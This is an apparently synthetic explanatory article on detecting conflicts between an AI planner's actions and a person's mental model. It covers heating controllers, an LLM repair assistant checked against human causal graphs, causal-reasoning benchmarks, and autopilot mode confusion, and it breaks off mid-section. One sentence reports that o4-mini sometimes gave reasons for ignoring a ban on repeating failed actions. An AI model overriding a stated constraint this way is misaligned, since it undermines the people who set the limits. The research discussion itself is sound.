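# Checking an AI planner's action against a human's mental model, and deciding when to ask the human

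## What is compared: the planner's action and the human's mental model

People now work with AI systems that choose actions, from thermostats that decide when to heat a house to coding assistants that edit files. When a system picks an action that the person did not expect, the system may be about to make a mistake or the person may have misunderstood the task, and the two cases can look identical from the outside. Researchers in AI planning, robotics and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have looked for ways to detect this mismatch before the system acts, and for rules about when the system should stop and ask the person.

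### Planners, beliefs and mental models

The planner is the part of an AI system that chooses the next action or a whole sequence of actions. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati) gives the standard definitions. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment, for example that the living room is at 16 °C, the boiler is off and nobody is home. An action has preconditions that must hold before it can happen, effects that add or remove facts, and a cost. The goal is the set of facts the planner must make true. A plan is a sequence of actions that achieves the goal from the current state, and the optimal plan has the lowest total cost.

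Often the planner cannot observe the whole state. A repair assistant diagnosing a cold radiator cannot see directly whether the pump or the valve has failed. It can assign a probability to each, say 70% and 30%, and revise both after every test. The technical term for these probabilities is the planner's belief. Basu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used such beliefs for two tasks in *Augmenting large language models with psychologically grounded models of causal reasoning*. In assembly, the probabilities covered which parts connect to which, and in troubleshooting, they covered which part or connection was causing the malfunction.

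A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 of "small-scale models" of reality, and to the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, who turned it into a theory in the early 1980s. People use mental models to describe, explain and predict the world. The models are simpler than the things they represent, and parts of them are usually wrong.

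For example, Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed Michigan residents and found two explanations of the home thermostat dial. Under the feedback theory, which heating engineers endorse, the furnace runs at a constant rate and the dial sets the temperature at which it switches off. Under the valve theory, the dial works like a gas pedal, so a higher setting makes the furnace produce more heat. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, based on small samples of a dozen of his own interviewees, 38 households in Wales and 43 college students. The valve theory is still useful because it correctly predicts that a lower setting burns less fuel, whereas one interviewee's husband used the feedback theory to conclude, wrongly, that turning the heat down for a while saves nothing.

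Both theories are about causes, and you can draw either as a graph with arrows from the dial to the furnace to the room. A mental model in that form is a human causal model. Basu, Tatlidil and colleagues (2025) crowdsourced such models to see whether they could help a robot "even when flawed". The repair assistant in the next section checks its actions against such a model.

When several people work together, their shared mental model is the overlap between their models of the task and of each other. Teammates with similar models can predict one another. Andrews and colleagues review a field study of 71 military combat teams in which the similarity of members' models predicted how well the team performed.

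### Three models that are easy to confuse

Comparing a planner's action with a person's expectations involves the AI's model of the task, the human's model of the task, and the AI's estimate of the human's model. The planner computes its action from its own model. The person's expectations come from their mental model, which no program can read, so an automatic check has to use the AI's estimate instead. Bremer's *When mental models grow (c)old* calls a researcher's picture of a user's thinking "a model of a model", and the phrase also fits the AI's estimate.

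For example, a heating controller might plan to start the boiler at four so that the living room is warm when Anna gets home at five. Before acting, it uses its estimate of Anna's mental model to predict the start time she would expect. If the two times differ, it sends a question to her phone.

Suppose the window is open but its sensor is stuck, so the controller's task model records it as shut. If the controller had the right facts, it would leave the boiler off. Anna thinks she closed the window and would not expect that, so the controller would ask her. With the stuck sensor, the boiler starts at four as usual, the check finds that this matches what Anna expects, and heat escapes through the open window. The error in the AI's task model has hidden a conflict that should have led to a question.

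Now suppose the window really is shut, but Anna believes that radiators warm a room at once and sees no reason to run the boiler in an empty house. If the estimate of her model is accurate, the check correctly predicts her surprise. But it is still a false alarm about the action, because four o'clock is the right time to start the boiler. People do react as Anna would. In a study Bremer describes, nine of fourteen participants tried to lower the target temperature when considering a smart heating system that warmed a room ahead of schedule.

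The estimate can understate or overstate what the human knows. If Anna understands pre-heating but the controller classifies her as a novice, it raises a false alarm by asking her about something she already expected. If she is a novice but the controller classifies her as an expert, it doesn't ask, and she walks in, finds the heating on and turns it off. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that this sort of error is especially hard for a robot to find. A robot can offer an explanation when it detects that the human's model is mistaken, but it may discover that its own estimate of that model is mistaken only when the explanation fails to satisfy the human.

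Watching what someone does doesn't settle what they think. One of Kempton's interviewees, Bill, fully believed the valve theory. He also had what he called a Calvinist feeling that it was sinful to turn the heat up high, so he sometimes set the temperature he wanted and waited in the cold. A program that saw only his thermostat settings would have concluded that he held the feedback theory. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* used a year of radiator records from 47 flats and found that 49% of households behaved in line with the feedback theory, but the residents' reasons for their settings may have varied.

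People have mental models of the AI as well as of the task, and their models of the AI can also be wrong. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction: Methods and Challenges* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) describes a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in a .gitignore file (which lists files to keep out of version control). The programmer may then send sensitive data to an outside company without noticing anything odd.

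### Where a conflict starts, and how the person takes it

*Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (Wen, 2023), a paper on industrial process control, defines human-AI conflict as a difference in how the operator and the AI observe, interpret or act on one or more variables. The differences typically arise in that order. In phantom braking, for example, a car's sensors register an obstacle that is not there, the software classifies the road as blocked, and the car brakes while the driver sees an empty lane. A conflict can also begin at interpretation, when the human and the AI draw different conclusions from the same readings, or at action.

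Wen defined a distance for each stage. For a single reading, the distance is the gap between the AI's value and the human's. For several readings, it is the square root of the summed squared gaps, and the same formula applies to control actions. For interpretation, Wen compared the probabilities that each side gives to the possible classifications, using cross-entropy, a standard measure of mismatch between two distributions. This is an awkward choice because cross-entropy is zero only when both sides are certain of the same answer. Two observers who give the same 60–40 probabilities to two classifications would score about 0.67, even though they agree. Wen used these distances to derive a conflict risk, which is the probability of conflict times its severity, with severity growing exponentially as the gap widens. Wen proposed the curves without accident data to support them, and concedes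 that human decision-making remains a black box, so the human values used in the distances are partly guesses.

Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026), in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, think the control-engineering approach is too narrow for disagreements in which both sides can give reasons. They sort conflicts by how the person sees the AI. They use "mental model" to mean the human's model of the AI, not the human's model of the task.

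Someone who sees the AI as an advanced tool will treat a disagreement with it as technical. For example, a person and a program judging a suspicious email may both check for a missing signature block, grammatical errors and a spoofed address, but weight these signs differently. The person can then compare the two sets of weights, check them against the evidence and, if need be, average them.

Someone who sees the AI as a teammate is more likely to reason in stories about people and motives, as a parole board does when it imagines a prisoner's life after release. If two stories are incompatible, averaging them isn't useful. The disagreement can also turn personal, and the person may see the AI as obstructive or as grabbing authority.

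Matthews and colleagues support the distinction with an experiment in which participants judged whether scenes in a simulated city held a threat, working with a robot that usually disagreed with them. Some could question the robot and hear it justify its view, and some also heard its "inner speech", a spoken version of its reasoning. The researchers expected both features to raise trust and willingness to compromise, but both did worse than a one-time message about how the robot worked or a statement of its good intentions. They suggest that conversation made the robot seem like a bad colleague, whereas participants might have seen a silent robot as just a fallible tool. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and call their theory preliminary. Inner speech has also had good effects in calmer, cooperative settings with physical robots.

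Wen's classification helps a designer locate the difference, and the one from Matthews and colleagues helps them decide what to do about it. An explanation that settles a technical dispute, for example, may only irritate someone who already feels challenged by a colleague.

### A conflict does not show who is wrong

In Wen's arithmetic, each party's reading is the true value plus that party's errors, so subtracting the human's reading from the AI's cancels the true value and leaves only the errors. If the room is really at 18 °C, the difference is 3 when the sensor reads 21 and Anna reads 18, and also when the sensor reads 18 and Anna reads 15, so it doesn't show which of them is wrong. If both read 21, the difference is zero even though both are wrong. Andrews and colleagues quote the psychologist Nancy Cooke, who says that members of a human team may have similar knowledge and yet "they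 could all be wrong".

| | Human's expectation is right | Human's expectation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's action is right** | They usually agree. They can still differ over two equally good routes, and then a question costs time and gains little. | The action looks like a mistake and is not, as with pre-heating. Giving way to the human makes the result worse. |
| **AI's action is wrong** | The human can catch the error, as a driver can in phantom braking. Giving way helps. | If both make the same error, the check finds nothing. If they make different errors, neither choice is safe. |

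A well-known case of a right action that looked wrong comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, in Seoul. The program contained something close to an estimated mental model. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, it first learned how humans play from thousands of expert games, then trained against versions of itself.

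On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo abandoned a group of stones to play in a different area of the board. According to Google's account of the match, the chance of a human playing that move was 1 in 10,000. Snell (2016), in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go*, quotes a report from the match in which the commentators could not judge the move and the European champion Fan Hui said, "It's not a human move." Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons that the program must have calculated a value for the move high enough to outweigh its low estimate of the chance that a human would play it. AlphaGo won the game, and DeepMind says the move helped, but a planner required to stay close to human expectations would have played a different one.

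In the fourth game, Lee Sedol's 78th move had the same 1-in-10,000 probability, and it led to his only win. That figure measured how unusual a move was, regardless of who played it, so it doesn't show that surprising moves are usually good. Go also differs from most work because a game ends within hours with a winner, and the only harm a bad move can do is lose the game. A surgeon or pilot who gets an equally strange recommendation has to judge it before seeing the outcome. Wen suggests immediately passing such disputes to a third person, which might work in a chemical plant but is hard to imagine in a braking car.

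### Four questions for each case

A comparison of systems should start with how each one represents the human's mental model and where that representation came from, because knowing only that the planner's action conflicts with the model settles little. The representation may be a graph, a set of probabilities or a record of past choices. Andrews and colleagues list observation, interviews, surveys, behavioural logs and concept maps among the ways to elicit a mental model. They warn that researchers measure only what they think to ask about, and that asking may itself change the model. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of people's models of AI systems and found that the type of system and the habits of each research community influenced the choice of method more than theory did. Two studies that both report a "mental model" may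 therefore have measured quite different things.

Here, a conflict means that the AI's chosen action fails a stated test of agreement with the human's mental model, so whether there is a conflict depends on the test. If Anna expects the boiler to start at 4:10 and it starts at 4:00, there is a conflict under a test that requires identical actions, but not under one that allows a 15-minute difference.

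After comparing its planned action with the one the person expects, the system can go ahead anyway, switch to the expected action, or explain itself. It can also consult, which means asking a question or seeking approval before acting, or defer, which means letting the person's judgement, or a model of it, decide. Deferring doesn't have to take up the person's time as consulting does, but it can lead the system to repeat the person's mistakes as well as use their knowledge.

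The remaining question is what the researchers found and how they measured it. Task scores, speed, trust and accidents avoided are all reasonable measures, but improving one may not improve the others. It also matters who the human was. A simulated user who always answers correctly and never tires of questions can show that a rule works in principle, but a designer still has to find out how many questions Anna will answer before she switches the controller to manual.

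## A repair assistant checked against a human's causal graph

When a wall lamp stops working, a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to answer written requests) can suggest what to check. It has general information about lamps, but it may be wrong about this one. *Augmenting large language models with psychologically grounded models of causal reasoning* tests a remedy in which another program compares each suggested step with a human causal model of the object. If the step doesn't fit, the program usually carries out a different one that does.

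The graph has one node for each part of the object, so the test for a conflict is unusually easy to write down once the task is described precisely.

### Repair as a partially observable decision problem

Someone fixing a lamp has to act before they know what is wrong with it. The standard mathematical model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. For an object with n parts, the main ingredients are as follows.

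| | Assembly | Troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|
| **States** | Which pairs of parts the assistant has tried, and which of them connected | Which parts and connections it has checked, and whether the object works again |
| **Actions** | Try to connect two parts: n(n−1)/2 possibilities | Inspect the connection between two parts, or replace a part: n(n−1)/2 + n possibilities |
| **Observations** | The two parts connect, or they don't | The action fixes the fault, or it doesn't |
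| **Rewards** | −1 per step, but n(n−1)/2 for the step that completes the object | −1 per step, but n(n−1)/2 + n for the step that repairs it |

A full definition also needs a transition model T(s′ | s, a), which is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′, and an observation model O(o | s′, a), which is the probability of then observing o. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. In the repair study, every probability in both models is 0 or 1, so actions never go wrong and replacing the faulty part always brings the light back.

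The reward is higher when the planner needs fewer steps. A lamp with four parts has six possible connections, so the planner can choose from six inspections and four replacements, or ten actions in all. The total reward is −1 − 1 + 10 = 8 if the third action repairs the lamp, but −9 + 10 = 1 if only the tenth does. A bicycle with twelve parts has 78 actions, so a planner that starts in the wrong place can waste far more steps.

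After each action, the planner revises its belief by Bayes' rule. The new probability of a state s′ is proportional to O(o | s′, a) multiplied by the sum, over all earlier states s, of T(s′ | s, a) times the old probability of s. In the four-part lamp, ten equally likely faults each start with probability 1/10. A check that doesn't find the fault rules out one of them, and the other nine rise to 1/9. Solving a POMDP means finding a rule that picks an action for every belief and maximizes the expected total reward.

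In the study, the language model had to do all of this implicitly. At every step, the program sent it a prompt describing the task, the parts and what each does, whether the job was finished, and every earlier action with its result. The model kept no memory between calls, so it had to work out from the prompt what was still possible. It replied with an action and a short rationale. Nobody could read the model's own belief, so the program kept a separate one, built from the human graph.

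### How the graph biases the belief

The program's belief has an entry for every possible connection and, in troubleshooting, for every part as well. An entry starts at α (alpha), the confidence in the human model, if the item appears in the human graph, and at 1 − α otherwise. The researchers set α to 0.9 throughout, so entries started at either 0.9 or 0.1.

Suppose the four parts of a lamp are a plug, a cord, a bulb and a body that holds and points the bulb. Someone who thinks current flows from the plug through the cord to the bulb would draw the arrows plug → cord → bulb. The connections plug–cord and cord–bulb then start at 0.9, and the other four connections, including bulb–body, start at 0.1.

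These values make more sense as scores than as probabilities. Each troubleshooting run has one true fault, so two connections can't both have a 90% chance of being the cause. The researchers treat the entries as independent, which keeps the arithmetic simple but allows such contradictions. The graph also gives all its connections the same score, so the program can't use it to decide whether to start with the plug or the bulb. The direction of the arrows doesn't matter either, because inspecting the connection between cord and bulb is the same action whichever of them affects the other.

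In practice, the human's causal graph divides the actions into favoured and unfavoured ones. The favoured actions form a short list, and the language model chooses the order in which to work through it.

### Two tests for a conflict

When the language model suggests an action, the program first checks whether the action is possible. It looks for the action in its own belief, after deleting every entry the assistant has already tried. If the action is missing, the model has either suggested something already tried or named a part the object doesn't have. In either case, the program discards the suggestion and carries out the highest-scoring action in its belief.

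If the action is possible, the program runs the graph test, which asks whether the connection or part appears in the human's graph. If it does, the program carries out the suggestion. If it doesn't, there is a conflict, but the program gives the language model some credit before deciding. It replaces the item's score with the average of its old value and β (beta), the confidence in the language model:

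new score = (1 − α + β) / 2

The program then carries out the action with the highest score. For two of the three language models, the researchers set β to 0.7 because they assumed that a language model deserves less confidence than an expert's graph. With α at 0.9, the new score is (1 − 0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.4, four times the old score. An untried connection from the graph still scores 0.9, so the program tries it first.

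The possibility test catches real mistakes, but they have little to do with anyone's mental model, since a list of parts and a record of past actions would be enough to run it. Only the graph test compares the planner's action with a human's understanding of how the lamp works. This difference matters when explaining where the benefits came from.

Neither test leads to a consultation. The program defers to a stored graph and never puts a question to a person.

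### Whether repeated suggestions can win

The researchers write that their framework "always cedes to human causal preferences" in a conflict, but they give two exceptions. The assistant can take an action outside the graph once it has tried everything in the graph, or if the language model suggests that action often enough for its score to exceed the others. The second exception depends on the value of β.

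The paper does not work out the second exception, so this calculation extends its formula. It assumes that each new suggestion averages the current score with β again. After k suggestions the score is β − (β − 0.1) / 2^k, which moves halfway towards β each time and never goes beyond it.

| Confidence in the language model (β) | 1st suggestion | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.400 | 0.550 | 0.625 | 0.663 | 0.70 |
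| 0.98 | 0.540 | 0.760 | 0.870 | 0.925 | 0.98 |
| 1.00 | 0.550 | 0.775 | 0.888 | 0.944 | 1.00 |

At β = 0.7, the score never reaches 0.9, however many times the model repeats its suggestion. At β = 0.98, it passes 0.9 on the fourth suggestion, and complete confidence would also take four. If the program instead restarts from 0.1 each time, as a literal reading of the formula implies, the score can never exceed 0.55 and repeating the suggestion makes no difference. The second exception therefore never applies to the two models with β at 0.7 on either reading.

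For the third model, GPT-4o, the researchers could see the probability it gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer, and they used the average as β. This average can easily exceed 0.9, since much of an answer in a fixed format is predictable whether or not the advice is good. GPT-4o was the only model that could have gradually weakened the human's preferences, and it was also the weakest planner of the three.

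### What the experiments found

The researchers simulated the assembly and repair of seven objects: a wall lamp, a desk lamp, a flashlight, a kerosene lamp, a bicycle, a sink and a toilet. For troubleshooting, they chose one symptom per object, such as a back wheel that doesn't spin, and looked up its possible causes in repair manuals. They tested three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, with and without the human graph. Each assembly result is an average of ten runs. For troubleshooting, they did ten runs for every possible location of the fault.

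Adding the graph and the two tests raised the average reward of all three models in both tasks.

| Language model | Gain in assembly | Gain in troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 305% | 57% |
| o3-mini | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| o4-mini | 32% | 12% |

A gain of 305% means about four times the original reward, but GPT-4o's original reward was very low. In assembly, GPT-4o on its own did worse than POMCP, an older planning algorithm that simulates many possible futures, even when POMCP had no information about the object. GPT-4o kept repeating instructions that had already failed, especially with complicated objects like the toilet, and each repetition lost it a point. The other two models on their own beat POMCP in assembly, whether or not POMCP had a human graph. In troubleshooting, the language models on their own did better than POMCP without the graph but worse than POMCP with it. When the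 language models were also given the graph, they beat both versions of POMCP.

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from human causal knowledge, because the study has no version with only the possibility test. That test would have stopped the repetitions without any theory of how a toilet works. The pattern of gains suggests that stopping repetitions accounts for much of the improvement. GPT-4o often repeated itself and gained the most. o4-mini also repeated itself, and sometimes gave a reason for ignoring the ban on repetition. The researchers thought o3-mini largely avoided this problem, and it gained the least in both tasks.

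The large gain in assembly supports the same conclusion. The graphs show how parts work together, which isn't always how they physically attach, and the researchers suspect that the graphs are less useful for assembly. They suggest trusting the language model as much as the graph for those tasks. If the graph's content were the main cause of the gains, we would expect the largest one in troubleshooting.

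### The lamp socket that wasn't there

o3-mini's suggestion for the wall lamp is a better example of the graph test. The model suggested inspecting the connection between the lightbulb and the lamp body, and its rationale mentioned a socket in the body. The lamp in the experiment had no socket. Its bulb connected directly to the cord, and the body only adjusted the direction of the light. The prompt included this description, but o3-mini's suggestion matched the usual design of a wall lamp instead.

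The suggestion would pass the possibility test because the bulb and the body are both real parts, but it would fail the graph test because the body doesn't help produce light in this design. With the graph, o3-mini's reward for troubleshooting the wall lamp rose from 56.7% of the maximum to 90%.

But the suggestion was wrong only because the researchers had simplified the lamp. They say that o3-mini's reasoning was quite sensible and that sockets are extremely common. In most people's homes, checking whether the bulb sits properly in its socket would be good advice, and testing that advice against a graph without a socket would delay it and slow the repair. The owner could settle a disagreement like this by looking at the lamp, so it is a good time for the assistant to ask. Some other language-model planners ask for help when they are unsure.

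The study can't show how often the graph would be the one that is wrong, because the researchers wrote the graphs themselves. They used expert knowledge from the internet and agreed on each graph among themselves. They also decided what the correct assembly and the possible faults were. The graphs therefore represent a well-informed consensus rather than any user's mental model, and an ordinary owner's graph would contain more mistakes.

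The researchers also kept the balance of confidence fixed by never varying α or β, and they assumed that an expert graph always deserves more trust than any language model. Human preferences prevailed in the conflicts by design, so the researchers didn't compare this rule with one that sometimes sides with the model. The off-switch game is a more direct way to study whether deferring to the human is beneficial.

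### Whether language models still need the help

The researchers argue for deferring to the graph on the grounds that language models are poor at causal reasoning. They claim that such models cannot represent and deliberate on symbolic material, and that human involvement will stay essential for tasks that rely on causal knowledge. They cite tests from 2024 and 2025, including one in which the best model scored only 0.48 out of 1 at finding causal relations in realistic texts. Their own experiments used models from the same two years.

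Newer models do much better on at least some causal tasks. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave models invented stories with tables of data and asked about causes, effects and what would have happened otherwise. The models could write and run code. For some questions, the data could not support any answer, and the model had to recognise this and decline. GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the tasks that had a right-or-wrong score, while the older GPT-5.5 passed 81.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 78.7%. Each run included only about 34 such tasks, so small differences mean little, but a model that was generally unable to reason about causes would be unlikely to pass 96% of them.

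High scores can mislead, though. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examined CLADDER, a popular program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Current reasoning models regularly get more than 90% of them right. The questions can't be properly solved without the description of the causal graph and the background conditions, yet deleting both lowered accuracy by at most 4.2 percentage points. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, reached 87% using superficial features of the text. In one case, removing "hard" from "hard-working" reliably changed GPT-5.2's answer from right to wrong.

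Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have probably learned the question generator's patterns from copies of its output online. On CounterBench, a similar test from a different team, the frontier models they tried scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than chance. CausalDS also generates its questions automatically and could eventually have the same problem, but it is newer, so models have had less opportunity to learn its patterns. The ability to run code may explain some of the difference in scores.

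Direct comparisons with people make the claimed human advantage look less general. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 language models the same causal problems that 48 university students had answered in an earlier experiment. Each problem had two independent causes of one effect, just as a dead bulb or a broken cord could explain why the lamp is dark. Finding that the bulb is dead makes a broken cord less likely, because the bulb already explains the darkness. Psychologists call this explaining away. The students showed this effect only weakly, while most of the models showed it strongly. Dettki (2025), in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, had found the effect in 27 of 30 models.

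The students also tended to treat the two causes as connected when the instructions described them as independent, and most of the models didn't. The students allowed more than the models did for causes that nobody had mentioned, which is useful in repair, where the lamp may be dark because of a power cut. The problems gave no exact probabilities, so there was no single correct answer, and Dettki and colleagues could compare ways of reasoning but not accuracy.

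These results weaken the claim that a person's graph is valuable because people reason about causes and language models don't. A better argument for using the person's graph is that the owner may know things about this particular lamp that the model has no access to. The socket example only partly supports this argument, since the prompt already described the lamp and a newer model might have followed that description. The repair researchers also leave open whether a language model could write an equally good graph.

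### Getting a graph from someone who isn't an expert

A graph meant to capture what an owner knows has to come from the owner. In *A comparison of methods to elicit causal structure*, Tatlidil, Sloman and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of getting a causal graph from ordinary people recruited online. All participants saw a diagram of the object and a table of what each part does.

In the intervention method, people answered a question about every pair of parts, in both directions, such as whether the lightbulb would still generate light if someone removed the outlet. A "no" added an arrow from the outlet to the bulb. The researchers then removed shortcuts, so if A affects B and B affects C, the graph normally has no direct arrow from A to C. In the drawing method, people saw the parts on a screen and drew the arrows themselves.

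The researchers compared the results with their own reference graphs. The hit rate is the share of correct arrows a person included, and the false-alarm rate is the share of incorrect arrows they included.

| Object | Hit rate: questions | Hit rate: drawing | False-alarm rate: questions | False-alarm rate: drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashlight | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Wall lamp | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
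| Kerosene lamp | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Bicycle | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

Questions produced more complete graphs, probably because they made people consider connections they would otherwise have overlooked. These graphs usually had more wrong arrows too. In the lamp experiment, people who answered questions were clearly better at telling right arrows from wrong ones. In a second experiment with ten objects, most of them more complex, the advantage was smaller and statistically significant for only three objects.

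Both kinds of error would affect the repair assistant. If the owner's graph lacks a real connection and the fault is there, a correct suggestion fails the graph test and the program works through everything in the graph first. Wall-lamp graphs have a hit rate of 0.73, so they leave out about one correct arrow in four. If the graph contains an invented connection, a pointless suggestion passes the test without anyone noticing a conflict.

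The intervention method also takes patience because an object with N parts needs N² questions, including those about the function of the whole object. A four-part lamp needs 16 questions, and a twelve-part bicycle needs 144. In *Structural vs. Functional Causal Models for Robotic Planning*, a thesis from the same research group, Kim (2025) tried to reduce the effort by letting people sort the parts into clusters before answering questions. The average hit rate stayed below 0.4 for all three objects tested.

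Tatlidil and colleagues suspect that people construct a causal graph in response to the method used to elicit it, rather than carrying a finished one in their heads. That would be a deeper problem than the number of questions. In the second experiment, the average graph had 21.8 arrows when it was built from people's answers to questions and 8.4 when people drew it. A language model's suggestion could then conflict with the graph a person drew but agree with the one built from their answers, even though their understanding of the bicycle hadn't changed.

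The wording of the question also affects the answers. Kim asked some people whether a part would still perform its function if another part were missing, and others whether it would keep its structural integrity. Kim meant the second question to reveal how parts fit together, but it often failed to do so. Pedals stay intact when you remove a bicycle's chain, so people answered "yes" and left out a connection that matters for assembly.

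In Kim's simulations, the better expert graph depended on the task. In assembly, a planner with an expert graph of physical structure earned 91.4% of the maximum reward, while one with an expert graph of functions earned 49.1%. In troubleshooting, the planner with the functional graph did better, earning 78.6% against 71.6%. An accurate graph of how a lamp works can therefore be the wrong one for checking an assembly step.

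Ordinary people's graphs did much worse in assembly. With the bicycle, they earned 10% to 19% of the maximum, depending on how the questions were worded. When Kim asked about function, the average bicycle graph had about 30 wrong connections and missed 5 of the 13 right ones. Only about 8 of its nearly 40 connections were right, so an α of 0.9 would be far too high. The gap was narrower in troubleshooting. For the desk lamp, people's graphs earned 53% to 69%, compared with 81% for the expert functional graph.

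Even so, a poor graph can be better than none. In their 2025 planner, Basu and colleagues used crowdsourced graphs as a starting belief for POMCP, without a language model. They reported a twofold average improvement in reward for assembly and a 1.4-fold improvement for troubleshooting, again in simulation. That planner had no test for conflicts and didn't need one, because it started from the human's expectations and revised them as results came in. The newer assistant keeps the graph and the language model separate, so it can detect conflicts between them.

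Some of the same researchers have since worked with live participants. Higger, Basu and colleagues (2026) built CITA, a system that gives a robot causal knowledge of an object so that the robot can help a person troubleshoot it. Robots with this knowledge helped more efficiently than those without it, and participants rated their help as better and the robots as more intelligent. These results are encouraging for causal graphs as a source of advice, but they leave open whether people would also be better served by a robot that withheld a suggestion because it conflicted with their own understanding of the lamp.

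## Autopilots that surprise pilots, and advice that matches a controller's own style

The repair assistant compared one suggestion at a time with a graph of a lamp. A pilot's mental model of an autopilot has to cover more, because the pilot uses it to predict what the autopilot will do after any series of button presses and changes in the flight. When the autopilot does something the pilot didn't predict, aviation researchers call it an automation surprise.

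Many of these surprises involve modes, which are settings that change how a machine responds to the same input. Mode confusion happens when the machine is in a different mode from the one its operator assumes. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, killing 87 people. The crew wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute. The display read "3.3", but the autopilot was in a mode where this meant 3,300 feet per minute. It was night and the weather was poor, so the pilots couldn't see the ground.

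An autopilot of this kind follows rules that its designers fixed in advance, so researchers can look for conflicts with the pilot's mental model before the system is built.

### How an MD-88 lost its altitude capture

In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) analysed an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

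The autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs. In vertical speed mode it climbs at a rate the pilot sets, in airspeed mode it climbs at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant, and in altitude hold it stays level. The pilot can also arm an altitude capture, which makes the aircraft stop climbing at a chosen height, and without one it keeps climbing.

The autopilot also has a levelling-off mode, shown on the display as ALT CAP. It enters this mode automatically when the aircraft gets close to the chosen height, and disarms the capture at the same moment. This is harmless as long as the pilot touches nothing, because the levelling-off mode will level the aircraft at the chosen height.

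In the simulator, air traffic control cleared the crew to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain dialled in 5,000, which armed the capture, and began climbing at about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, the captain switched to airspeed mode. Three seconds later, the autopilot went into levelling-off mode and disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode with nothing to limit the climb.

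As the aircraft passed through its assigned height, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The autopilot had armed, but the captain's own adjustment had cancelled the altitude capture that followed. The captain pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. Researchers call this sequence "kill the capture". The only warning that the autopilot had become vulnerable to it was a small display window changing from "ALT" to blank.

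### Running the pilot and the autopilot side by side

Rushby described both the autopilot and the pilot's mental model as finite-state machines. A finite-state machine lists the states something can be in and how each event moves it from one state to another.

The autopilot's state consists of which of the four pitch modes it is in and whether the capture is armed. Rushby left out actual speeds and heights because only the changes of mode mattered. The pilot's mental model is simpler. It has no levelling-off mode and records only whether the pilot expects a capture. Pressing the capture button turns this expectation on or off, and reaching the chosen height turns it off.

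Six events can change these states. The pilot can press the capture button or select vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold, and the aircraft can get near the chosen height or reach it.

Leaving out a mode isn't automatically a mistake. A pilot may know about the levelling-off mode and reasonably regard it as a detail of how the capture works. Rushby's test for a conflict therefore allows for it. The two machines agree if

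pilot expects a capture = (capture is armed OR pitch mode is levelling off)

and any state in which one side of this equation is true and the other false is a potential surprise.

A model checker is a program that looks for such states exhaustively. The one Rushby used, Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), starts from the initial state, applies every event that could happen next, and does the same for each new state it reaches. It stops when it finds a violation or runs out of new states. Since the number of states is finite, this covers every possible sequence of events, however long. When the equation fails, the program prints the events that led there. For the MD-88 it printed this sequence in 0.24 seconds:

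| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects a capture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft gets near the chosen height | Levelling off | No | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes |

In the row where the aircraft nears the chosen height, the capture is no longer armed, but the equation still holds because the aircraft is levelling off. The equation fails only when the pilot selects vertical speed.

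Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, drew the same problem as a diagram. The pilot's model has three states: capture active, capture not active, and altitude hold. The real autopilot has two different states for flying a capture, which the researchers merged into one so that the diagrams would match. In the merged diagram, selecting vertical speed during a capture sometimes ends the capture and sometimes leaves it running, while in the pilot's model the capture always keeps running.

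The usual alternative is to put test pilots in a simulator. They behave more like real pilots than a single yes-or-no variable does, but they can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby argues from experience in hardware design that searching all of a simplified model tends to find more faults than searching part of the real system. The simplification can also produce false alarms, because Rushby's rules allow physically impossible sequences, such as arriving at a height before getting near it. Someone therefore has to check whether a reported surprise could really happen.

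### Each repair revealed another surprise

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already examined the design by hand and found the kill-the-capture problem. They proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its target height and went into altitude hold. Rushby made this change to the autopilot's rules and ran the checker again.

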